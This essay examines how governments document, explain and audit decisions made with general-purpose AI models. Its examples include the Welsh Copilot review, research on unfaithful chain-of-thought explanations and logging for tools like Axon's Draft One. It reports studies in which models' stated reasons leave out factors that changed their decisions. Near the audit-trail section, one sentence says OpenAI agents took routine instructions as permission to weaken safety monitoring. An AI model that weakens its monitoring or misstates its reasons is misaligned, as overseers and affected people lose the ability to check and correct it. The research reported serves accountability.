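A decision in Wales shows how an important use of AI can fit the description of a routine one. Industry Wales was a company owned by the Welsh Government that supported manufacturing and oversaw several industry forums. In early 2025 officials reviewed its future, interviewing 28 people from the company, the forums, government and business. Copilot then analysed the responses and presented the key findings, according to the Welsh Government's *Sector Development Wales Partnership (Trading as Industry Wales)* (2025). Officials checked the result and corrected details such as grammar but made "no material changes". Evans (2025), the minister responsible, announced the outcome that October, and the government said it would dissolve the company.

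The company's board did not see the review until January 2026. Its chair, Keith Ridgway, told the Welsh parliament's *Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee* (2026) that he had been "alarmed" to read about Copilot. He thought officials should have brought the findings to the board for checking. Adam Price, a member of the committee, worried that Copilot might have given too much weight to the loudest voices. This is hard to check from the review, which reports, for example, that "a significant proportion" of interviewees would not rely on the company's market intelligence, but gives no number.

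The committee later criticized the use of AI in the decision. According to Morning Star's *Senedd report criticises use of AI in government decision* (2026), a government spokesman replied that Copilot had only produced transcripts and grouped comments into themes, while officials had done the detailed analysis and assessed the options. That is hard to reconcile with the review's own account of how it arrived at the key findings. But nobody has shown that Copilot misrepresented the interviews or that the minister would have decided differently without it. Copilot also took over work that officials would otherwise have done themselves, rather than replacing a specialized tool.

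Britain's mandatory standard did not apply, because devolved governments decide whether to adopt it. If it had applied, officials could have argued that the use was in scope, because the decision concerned a particular organization and Copilot did the first analysis of what people had submitted, much like the consultation tool that the annex includes. They could also have argued that it was out of scope, because it was a one-off use of office software to transcribe and summarize conversations, like the meeting summaries that the annex excludes. Under the American rules, transcribing and summarizing an interview is one of the 20 common uses. An agency that considered its officials' judgement the principal basis for the closure could have reported Copilot's part in it as a single line.

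The public learned about Copilot because officials had described its role in the review's methodology section. The board and the committee read about it there, and the Welsh Government's *ATISN 26822* (2026) released the full review in April 2026 in answer to a freedom of information request. A note like this takes little effort to write and, unlike a line about Copilot in a register, identifies the decision the model contributed to. But the company's board received the review three months after the minister had announced the closure, too late to question the findings before she acted on them.

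## Explaining a decision: inspectable scores and generated reasons

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs the reasons for it, which a register entry doesn't contain. An applicant who loses a benefit must know which facts counted against them before they can correct a false one or argue that a true one shouldn't matter. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected.

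A hand-coded system can show which rule an applicant failed to meet, and a scoring tool can show the arithmetic behind a score. A general-purpose model produces a paragraph of prose, which is easier to read than either but harder to trust as an account of how the decision was made. Researchers have tested these models' explanations directly, but mostly on invented cases and exam questions rather than decisions in working offices.

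### A score worked out by hand

Logistic regression is a common way to turn facts about a case into a probability. An algorithm uses past cases to find a weight for each input. To score a new case, the software multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a fixed starting value, and converts the total into a probability.

Suppose a benefits office uses three inputs to estimate the chance that an application contains an error, and investigates every application that scores above 50%. With invented weights, one applicant's score might look like this:

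| Input | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier overpayments | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Addresses in the past year | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Proof of income missing (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.4** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−total), where e is about 2.718. For a total of 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67, so the probability is 1 / 1.67, or 60%, and the office investigates.

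The last column explains the score. The missing proof of income contributed most, and if the applicant sends it in, the total falls to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. Suppose instead that the office counted one address twice because of a spelling mistake. Correcting this takes the total to −0.1 and the probability to 48%, so the applicant can show that the mistake caused the investigation.

The contributions add up only before the total is converted to a probability. Missing proof of income always adds 1.6 to the total, but it raises this applicant's probability by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 points for someone with one address and no earlier overpayments. The arithmetic also doesn't justify the weights, which may reproduce past investigators' mistakes. But the applicant can at least see that a second address counts against them and object.

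### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a score of this kind since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children's welfare to investigate. Staff don't use it to screen allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which they must investigate anyway, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool.

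The first version used logistic regression. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes its replacement, which uses LASSO, a related method that sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero. It kept 126 of 451 possible inputs. The developers also tried two black-box methods, each of which combines hundreds of decision trees. They compared how often each model gave a higher score to a child who was later removed from home than to one who was not. LASSO did so 76.0% of the time and the black-box methods 76.3% and 75.8%, so the county lost almost no accuracy by choosing a model that people can read. The developers said they chose LASSO because a simple set of weights is easier to implement and debug. They did not give families' entitlement to an explanation as a reason.

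In practice, families and staff see much less of the model than they could. Call screeners see only a score from 1 to 20 on a coloured bar, or a notice that the case is high-risk or low-risk. The 2019 report lists the inputs but refers readers to the county for the weights, and hardly anyone could follow all 126 of them.

Even the list of inputs gave critics something specific to dispute. HRDAG (2023), a group of data analysts who worked on the audit with the ACLU, objected that some inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families and left them "no means of recourse". For example, one input in the 2019 list is whether the alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail, which someone who has been jailed can't change by behaving differently. In the county's favor, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) found that differences in outcomes between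 Black and white children shrank after the county introduced the tool, although the county changed other policies at the same time.

The documentation also helps readers interpret the score. Allegheny County's current web page describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But Vaithianathan and colleagues trained the 2019 version to predict court-ordered removal from home, which depends partly on what the agency and the courts do. They acknowledged this problem, compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, and found a positive correlation.

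### Scores that nobody outside can read

A readable scoring method is of little help to people who can't see its weights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its maker treated the weighting of the inputs as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records behind the scores. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy.

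Defendants never had an explanation of COMPAS's weights, so they would not lose one if a court replaced it with a general-purpose model. Families in Allegheny County would have more to lose from a similar switch. An office planning a switch therefore needs to find out what reasons people could actually get from the old tool, which may be far fewer than its design allowed.

### What a language model produces when asked why

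A language model generates an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. If a caseworker asks why it recommended refusing an application, it generates the explanation the same way, from the conversation so far, rather than looking up a stored list of weights. The explanation may be what researchers call "faithful", meaning that it names the factors that produced the recommendation, but nothing in the process guarantees this.

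Many newer models also generate a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, but it can still leave out something important.

A model's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that were meant to differ in only one characteristic. When a model approved one version and rejected the other, the researchers checked whether its reasoning cited that characteristic. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Although the finances were identical, one explanation treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, while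 the other said that creditworthiness outweighed it.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The researchers found other unmentioned effects of a few percentage points in hiring and university admissions, where the gender and race effects favoured women and minority applicants. They caution that some edits may have changed more than the intended characteristic. Still, a regression model would have given the same debt the same weight in both versions, and anyone with the list of inputs could have checked whether it included religion.

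### How often the explanation leaves out the cause

Many researchers test a model's explanations by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with models that are now obsolete. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, and the models followed the pattern without ever mentioning it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*).

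Models trained to reason at length do better, but the results vary widely:

- Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.
- Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a different test, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.
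- Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Young also compared three ways of judging whether a response mentioned the hint, and the overall rate differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same responses. These experiments show that omissions are common, but they don't provide a dependable error rate an agency could quote for its own model.

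Using a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A caseworker who reads or saves only the final answer could miss most of these mentions.

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and gave the reason that they were in different hemispheres. It often also answered no when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, this time giving the reason that it made little sense to compare places on different continents.

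The share of pairs with such a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These rates are much lower than one might expect from the hint tests, partly because they cover all the questions, while the hint tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer. The researchers could not rule out that rewording a question made a model recall different facts. Either way, a benefits office could send two applicants sensible-looking letters that applied different standards to them.

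All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so current rates may be better or worse.

### The case for generated explanations

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar case, such as whether a similar patient probably has heart disease. Across 7,000 comparisons, seeing the explanation improved predictions for all 18 models tested, removing 11% to 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model itself.

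However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Explanations that are informative on average may be good enough for a developer studying thousands of answers, but an applicant receives only one letter and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

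Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a model's computation leaves things out, and in some models more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but it doesn't help the loan applicant much, because the omitted fact changed the decision.

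Barez and colleagues reasonably suggest continuing to use chains of thought to communicate, but not relying on them without further checks as evidence of how a model works. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way of interpreting models.

### Changing a fact and running the case again

An office can check an explanation by changing one fact in the case and seeing whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system finds an odd response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and generates new responses to each version. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which suggests the names had misled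 the model.

A full investigation costs about $1–2, which is affordable for a disputed benefits claim. It also doesn't require access to the model's internals. Relins and Birks point out that agencies using a commercial model through its supplier don't have this access. It might not help much at present, since Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none made it easier to predict which edits would change the response.

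For example, the caseworker could remove the applicant's nationality and run the original and edited prompts 30 times each. Repetition matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against treating a single run as definitive. This method reveals only the effects somebody thinks to test, and the office needs the original prompt and access to the same version of the model.

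### Reasons that readers can check for themselves

People can also check some reasons without knowing how the model arrived at them. Suppose a refusal letter cites a bank statement showing savings above the legal limit. The applicant can compare the statement with the limit. If the law requires refusal above that limit, a correct citation justifies the decision, however the model reached it.

This works less well when officials have discretion, as they do when choosing whom to investigate. A letter might correctly say that an applicant has had two addresses, but hundreds of applicants whom the office did not investigate may have had two addresses as well. The explanations in the loan experiment had the same weakness. Both described real debts, so someone had to compare cases to discover the inconsistency.

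A US federal agency must publicly explain a new rule and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. The Department of Transportation has reportedly been planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, according to Ascher (2026) in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Opponents of such a rule could check the studies, costs and court decisions it cited, as they could if a civil servant had drafted it. But they would find it harder to tell whether officials had chosen the rule for those reasons or had asked Gemini to defend a choice they had already made. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends that officials reviewing a draft also see the prompts behind it, because models tend to produce what users want to hear.

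Ascher would also rule out using a model where checking its output takes as much work as doing the analysis from scratch. A lawyer can readily check a claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not a claim that it is consistent with every relevant precedent. Summaries of public comments are hard to check because an official might have to read thousands of comments to discover that a summary left out an important objection. Ascher suggests that agencies first try the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the analysis their staff produced at the time.

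## Audit trails: what must be stored to reconstruct a decision

An office can rerun a disputed case with one fact changed only if it kept the original prompt and everything sent with it. The necessary record is short for a scoring tool but much longer for a general-purpose model, and even a complete record may not let an auditor reproduce the model's answer. The evidence comes from tests of a language model, released chatbot logs and a police product, but none of it covers an office that switched from specialized software to a general-purpose model.

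### Two records compared

Suppose a scoring tool or a general-purpose model flags an application, and the benefits office decides to investigate the applicant. The table lists what an outsider would need in each case to reconstruct the office's decision.

| Item | Scoring tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fixed set of facts | The full prompt, earlier messages in the conversation and any uploaded files |
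| Hidden instructions | None | Text that the supplier or the wrapper adds to the prompt |
| Retrieved documents | None | The passages the system looked up, as they read that day |
| Version | Version of the tool | Exact version of the model and of the wrapper |
| Settings | The score that triggers an investigation | Sampling settings, which control how far chance affects the wording |
| Tool actions | None | Each search, database query or message, and what came back |
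| Output | A score or label | The first draft, and the result of any earlier step |
| Official's action | Accepted or overrode the score, with name and time | The same, plus every edit to the draft |

The scoring tool's record would fit on one line of a spreadsheet. The general-purpose model's record has more items, mostly because the model can use almost any text and an auditor can't tell from the applicant's file alone what it used. If the system consulted a page of official guidance, for example, the record needs a copy of the page as well as the link, because someone may rewrite the page before the applicant appeals.

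The office may be unable to collect some of these items. A caseworker using an ordinary chatbot website sees the prompt and the answer but not the supplier's hidden instructions, and may not know which version of the model replied. A wrapper can save most of the items automatically, but the office has to request this when ordering it, or the early records will be missing, as they were in Birmingham. Few of the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied had AI-specific logging requirements.

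### Why a replay can give a different answer

If an auditor replays a scoring tool's decision and gets a different score, either the record is wrong or someone has changed the tool. Replay is therefore a strong check, but a general-purpose model weakens it in three ways.

The first is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next, and the software then picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

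Rerunning a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is. A different group size can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that different token.

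The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave the model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

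Both birthplaces are correct, so differences in wording don't necessarily matter. A benefits office would care whether the recommendation changed, which this test did not measure. But a borderline recommendation could change for the same reason the birthplace answer did.

The researchers also showed that this variation is avoidable. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new method was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests in a separate test on a smaller model. An office that runs its own model could accept that delay for important decisions, but one that uses a commercial service depends on its supplier to offer the option. The new method guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software.

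The variation builds up when a system works in steps. Suppose a model summarizes an application, lists concerns based on the summary, and then recommends whether to investigate. If each step has a 90% chance of producing the same output from the same input, the chance of reproducing the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For an agent that takes ten such steps, it is about 35%. An office can limit the problem by storing the result of every step. An auditor can then test the recommendation using the original summary, so differences in a newly generated summary don't affect the test.

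Model retirement is harder to get around. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, someone who pasted in a prompt from 2024 could be testing a system that had no part in the original decision. An agency can keep a copy of a downloadable model, but not of one it reaches only through a supplier's service.

### Reading a record and replaying it

An auditor who can't replay a decision can still read the record of what the model received, what it wrote and what the official changed, even after the supplier has retired the model. This is enough for many complaints. For example, if the model's summary lists three addresses for an applicant and the stored application lists two, the auditor can find the mistake without running anything.

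An auditor can't tell how typical an answer was just by reading it. If the same model is still available, the auditor can run the stored prompt 100 times to see how often the answer recurs, though this won't show whether it was right. A recommendation to investigate that appears in 98 runs reflects a stable tendency in how the model treats the case, while one that appears in 55 was close to a coin toss.

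Without an exact replay, the auditor also has to trust the record more. Replaying a scoring tool's decision would probably expose a false log entry, but a false entry in a chatbot's log might look like ordinary variation in its output. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, so an office should keep its logs where the model cannot alter them.

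### What released chatbot logs contain

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his work. In January 2025 somebody asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for the full export of his account under the Freedom of Information Act. The department refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). An export includes a readable file of the conversations and a separate file of metadata, and Kyle's account mixed personal and official use. Converting the metadata and picking out the official part would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

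The department suggested a narrower request, and in March it released *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The document contains seven questions and their answers, including which podcasts the minister should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It has no dates, so a reader can't tell whether an answer arrived before or after a particular decision. It also omits settings and model versions. Kyle asked twice, in slightly different words, what "digital inclusion" means, and got a list of five elements the first time and a single paragraph the second.

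Reporters in Washington State asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Everett and Bellingham replied fastest and most fully. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) matched the logs to letters the cities had sent. ChatGPT had written all or part of about half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes a Bellingham employee who had ChatGPT write the reply to a resident's complaint about unploughed snow, then added four words.

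Under state guidelines in place since 2023, employees were supposed to label AI-generated text with the model, the exact prompt and the name of the human reviewer. None of the documents the reporters reviewed had such a label. In this case, the log ChatGPT kept by default was a better record than the labels employees were supposed to write.

The logs could also reflect well on staff. When ChatGPT summarized 29 public comments on Everett's city plan as raising "significant concerns" about rapid development, an employee objected that the comments were mostly supportive of more housing. The finished plan does not record this check. Sanford found many errors in ChatGPT's drafts but concluded that staff had corrected most of them.

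A prompt can also reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the finished document. Bellingham was choosing a supplier to replace its utility billing software (NWPB, 2026). KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the logs show an employee asking ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "favor" one company. The city then announced an independent investigation. The messages don't establish what effect the request had on the award, but someone reading only the published requirements would have had no reason to ask whether they were written to favor a company.

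These logs existed because people had used accounts that saved them. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so the services had not saved her chats. She considered that work "transitory", a category with looser requirements under Washington's record-retention rules. She said she now makes sure to log in.

British guidance leaves a similar gap. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, announced advice for public authorities in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). Most of the advice concerns requests that members of the public write with AI, but the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* also covers officials' own use. The Freedom of Information Act applies to prompts and outputs from work use if the authority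 holds them. If a chatbot keeps past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. It should also move official material into its main records system and set a period for keeping it. But this advice applies to what the tool has kept, and it doesn't tell authorities to choose tools that keep conversations.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

The designers of Draft One, a product for writing police reports, decided against keeping the drafts it generates. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells the product, which uses a version of the model behind ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it is accurate, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own system. Draft One took over work that officers had done themselves, so it is only an analogy for replacing a specialized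 tool, but it is direct evidence about keeping records of generated text.

In July 2025 EFF, an American digital-rights group, found that Axon's Draft One did not save its drafts. An Axon product manager had explained this to police customers by saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained, so once the officer closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written.

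EFF gives the example of a report that says a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Draft One works from audio, so the model could not have seen a gesture. The officer may have added the gesture from memory, or the model may have guessed it from the conversation. These possibilities have very different consequences in court, and only the model's first draft would show which one happened.

*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reproduces a statement in which Axon defended the design. Axon argued that police departments had always kept only the final report, and that Draft One recorded every use in a log that nobody could alter. Axon has a point about the log, since most chatbots would not give a police department one. The comparison with old drafts is weaker, because an officer who revises their own draft witnessed the events it describes, while a model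 that drafts a report did not.

Even finding the reports was difficult. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list which reports had been written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each one to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI, which it could search for. Axon has since added a feature that reports each officer's use of Draft One.

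### California's rule and what it leaves out

While Axon was defending its design, California passed SB 524, which became Penal Code section 13663 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Police agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are correct.

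The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and associations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it. In *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated the danger with the case of an AI tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. A reviewer who had the recording and the first draft could trace such a mistake to the software, but in a signed report alone it would look like the professional's own conclusion.

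Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature for keeping original drafts, which it dates to December 2025 and attributes to new legislation. The feature is off by default, so an agency outside California can easily continue without it. If an agency turns it on, a defence lawyer who obtains both the first draft and the signed report can compare them and see what changed overall.

Draft One's records are still incomplete. Officers can now speak or type details for the software to include before it writes a draft. The log notes that an officer added details, but the system doesn't store the details themselves. If the saved draft mentions a threatening gesture, a reader can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up. An agency can also let officers generate a report from their notes without a recording, which leaves nothing to compare the draft with. California's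 law doesn't require agencies to keep these notes, the model version or the edits between the first draft and the final report.

An agency can block Draft One for certain kinds of incident, and by default the software does not write reports about felonies or arrests. The log also records the incident type an officer enters with each request, so a supervisor can see if an officer was denied a draft, changed the incident type and tried again.

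An agency can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a report. These edits are weaker evidence that an officer checked the report, because moving words around counts as a change.

Deletion rules can remove records needed to reconstruct a decision. An agency can set Draft One to delete a draft when it deletes the recording behind it. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, the draft will be deleted while the report is still in use, which would break California law. Axon warns agencies with such policies not to use the setting.

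Even if the drafts are kept, the public may not be able to see them. EFF notes that some jurisdictions, including California, withhold this kind of police document from people who request it. The likely readers are prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges.

### An immigration agent's use-of-force report

A Chicago case shows what record remains when an officer uses an ordinary chatbot. In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis issued a 223-page opinion on how immigration agents had treated protesters and journalists (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Opinion and Order* (2025)). In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a short sentence and several images and asking it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. Ellis had found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage, and wrote that this practice "may explain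 the inaccuracy of these reports" (Lauer's *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (2025)).

The court learned of the prompt because a camera happened to be recording. Nothing in Lauer's account suggests the agency logged it, and it was unclear whether the agency had any AI policy. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, called the agent's method a "nightmare scenario". Courts judge force partly by what the particular officer perceived at the time, and a model given one sentence and a few pictures has to invent most of those perceptions.

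The footnote suggests a possible cause of the errors but is not a finding. *Federal judge's report shares details on use of force* (Kawash and Nuñez, 2025) reports that an appeals court had already blocked the order the opinion explained. The judge let the plaintiffs drop the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Chicago Headline Club et al v. Noem et al*.

California's law would not have preserved this prompt. It covers state and local agencies, and it defines AI as software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. A local officer who typed a sentence into ChatGPT and attached photographs could argue that the law didn't apply, even though that method leaves a court with less to check than Draft One does.

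### Objections to keeping everything

A fuller record also holds more private information. The Washington logs included details of an open police investigation and of employees' performance reviews. Records officers redacted these, but other sensitive personal details did not meet the legal threshold for redaction and went to the reporters. Employees had also asked ChatGPT how to decline a birthday invitation and how to help a colleague with ADHD. A benefits office that stored every prompt would hold a second copy of its applicants' medical letters, which a thief could steal from the log without breaking into the case files.

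This is a good reason to restrict who can read the log, and to give staff separate work accounts so that private conversations stay out of it. It is a weaker reason to keep no log at all, since the prompts have already gone to the supplier. California's law addresses that risk separately by limiting what suppliers may do with police data.

Text records take little space to store. A 10,000-word prompt takes up about 60 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would fit in six gigabytes. Video and images need far more space, but agencies often have to keep those anyway. Finding and reviewing the right material later is a bigger problem than storing it. Kyle's department refused the first request because of the staff time it would take, and Seattle was still releasing its logs in instalments when the other two cities had finished.

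Staff may also avoid a tool that records them. An employee who knows that a reporter could read every prompt might use a private phone instead, which would leave the office with no record. The evidence for this is thin. Some officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues described "self-censorship" and cut back their projects before involving compliance staff, which suggests that people change their behaviour to avoid scrutiny. But nobody in the cases above has shown that logging drove employees away from an approved chatbot.

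An office could reduce the temptation by keeping full records only when a model contributes to a decision about a person, and deleting records of ordinary drafting help after a few weeks. Someone would then have to sort the uses correctly, the same difficulty registers have with Copilot. It would be safer for the wrapper to keep everything for a short time and automatically keep any conversation linked to a case number for longer. The longer period has to outlast the applicant's appeal deadline, or the office will delete the record before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

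## How human sign-off works and when it stops catching errors

A log can record that an official approved a draft, but not whether the official would have noticed a mistake in it. That depends on what the official knew, how long they had and how easily they could refuse. Researchers have run experiments on doctors working with language models, and agencies in Britain and Nevada have published figures from their own projects. All of this evidence applies only by analogy, because these agencies gave a model work that staff had been doing, rather than using it to replace a specialized tool.

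### From an output to a signature

Sign-off can stop a bad decision only if an official receives the output, has information about the case that didn't come from the software, has time to compare the two, has the authority to refuse, and leaves a record of what they did. The table shows how these steps change when a benefits office moves from a risk score to a finished draft.

| Step | With a risk score | With a finished draft |
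|---|---|---|
| Receives an output | A number, with the decision still to write | A reasoned decision, ready to sign |
| Has independent information | Must open the file to write anything | Can sign without opening the file |
| Has time | The office allows time to read and write | The office expects to save that time |
| Has authority to refuse | Writes a different decision | Discards a finished decision and writes another |
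| Leaves a trace | Reasons in the official's own words | A signature, plus any edits the system saves |

Replacing a model that produces scores with one that drafts letters mostly affects how much independent information the caseworker has. A caseworker can't write a refusal letter from a score of 60% alone, so they have to read the application and may notice a mistake while doing so. If the model drafts the letter, the caseworker can read its description of a bank statement without looking at the statement itself. Similarly, an employee checking a MiDAS fraud finding might have seen only averaged wages.

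The official still has the formal authority to reject a draft, but doing so means an hour's work that the office no longer allows time for. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed German officials, who said that staff outside digital units were often so busy that they saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as a burden.

### Errors passed and hours saved

Simple arithmetic gives the number of bad decisions that get through:

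errors passed = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a model drafts 10,000 decisions, 5% contain a serious error, and officials catch 60% of those errors. They miss the other 40%, so 200 bad decisions go out (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40). A better model doesn't necessarily reduce this number. If the error rate halves to 2.5%, but officials who rarely see a mistake relax and catch only 20%, 200 bad decisions still go out. The calculation also leaves out any correct drafts that officials make worse.

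Catching more errors usually takes longer. Suppose an official needs an hour to write a decision without the model. With invented catch rates, three ways of checking 10,000 drafts might compare like this:

| Time spent checking each draft | Share of errors caught | Errors passed | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 400 | about 9,200 hours |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 200 | 7,500 hours |
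| 45 minutes | 90% | 50 | 2,500 hours |

Lengthening each check from 15 minutes to 45 catches another 150 errors and takes another 5,000 hours, or about 33 hours for each error. That may be worthwhile if the error would leave a family without income. But managers see the hours saved by shorter checks every month and learn about most of the errors only if applicants appeal, so they have a reason to move towards the five-minute check.

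### What experiments say about the share caught

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies then do harm because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. Green would require an agency to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts the tool.

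This critique predates ChatGPT and mainly concerns tools that score or classify, so it is also a reason not to assume that sign-off worked well before a switch. But the evidence on officials is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. The experiments also tested whether people trusted software more than human experts, not whether they could spot its mistakes.

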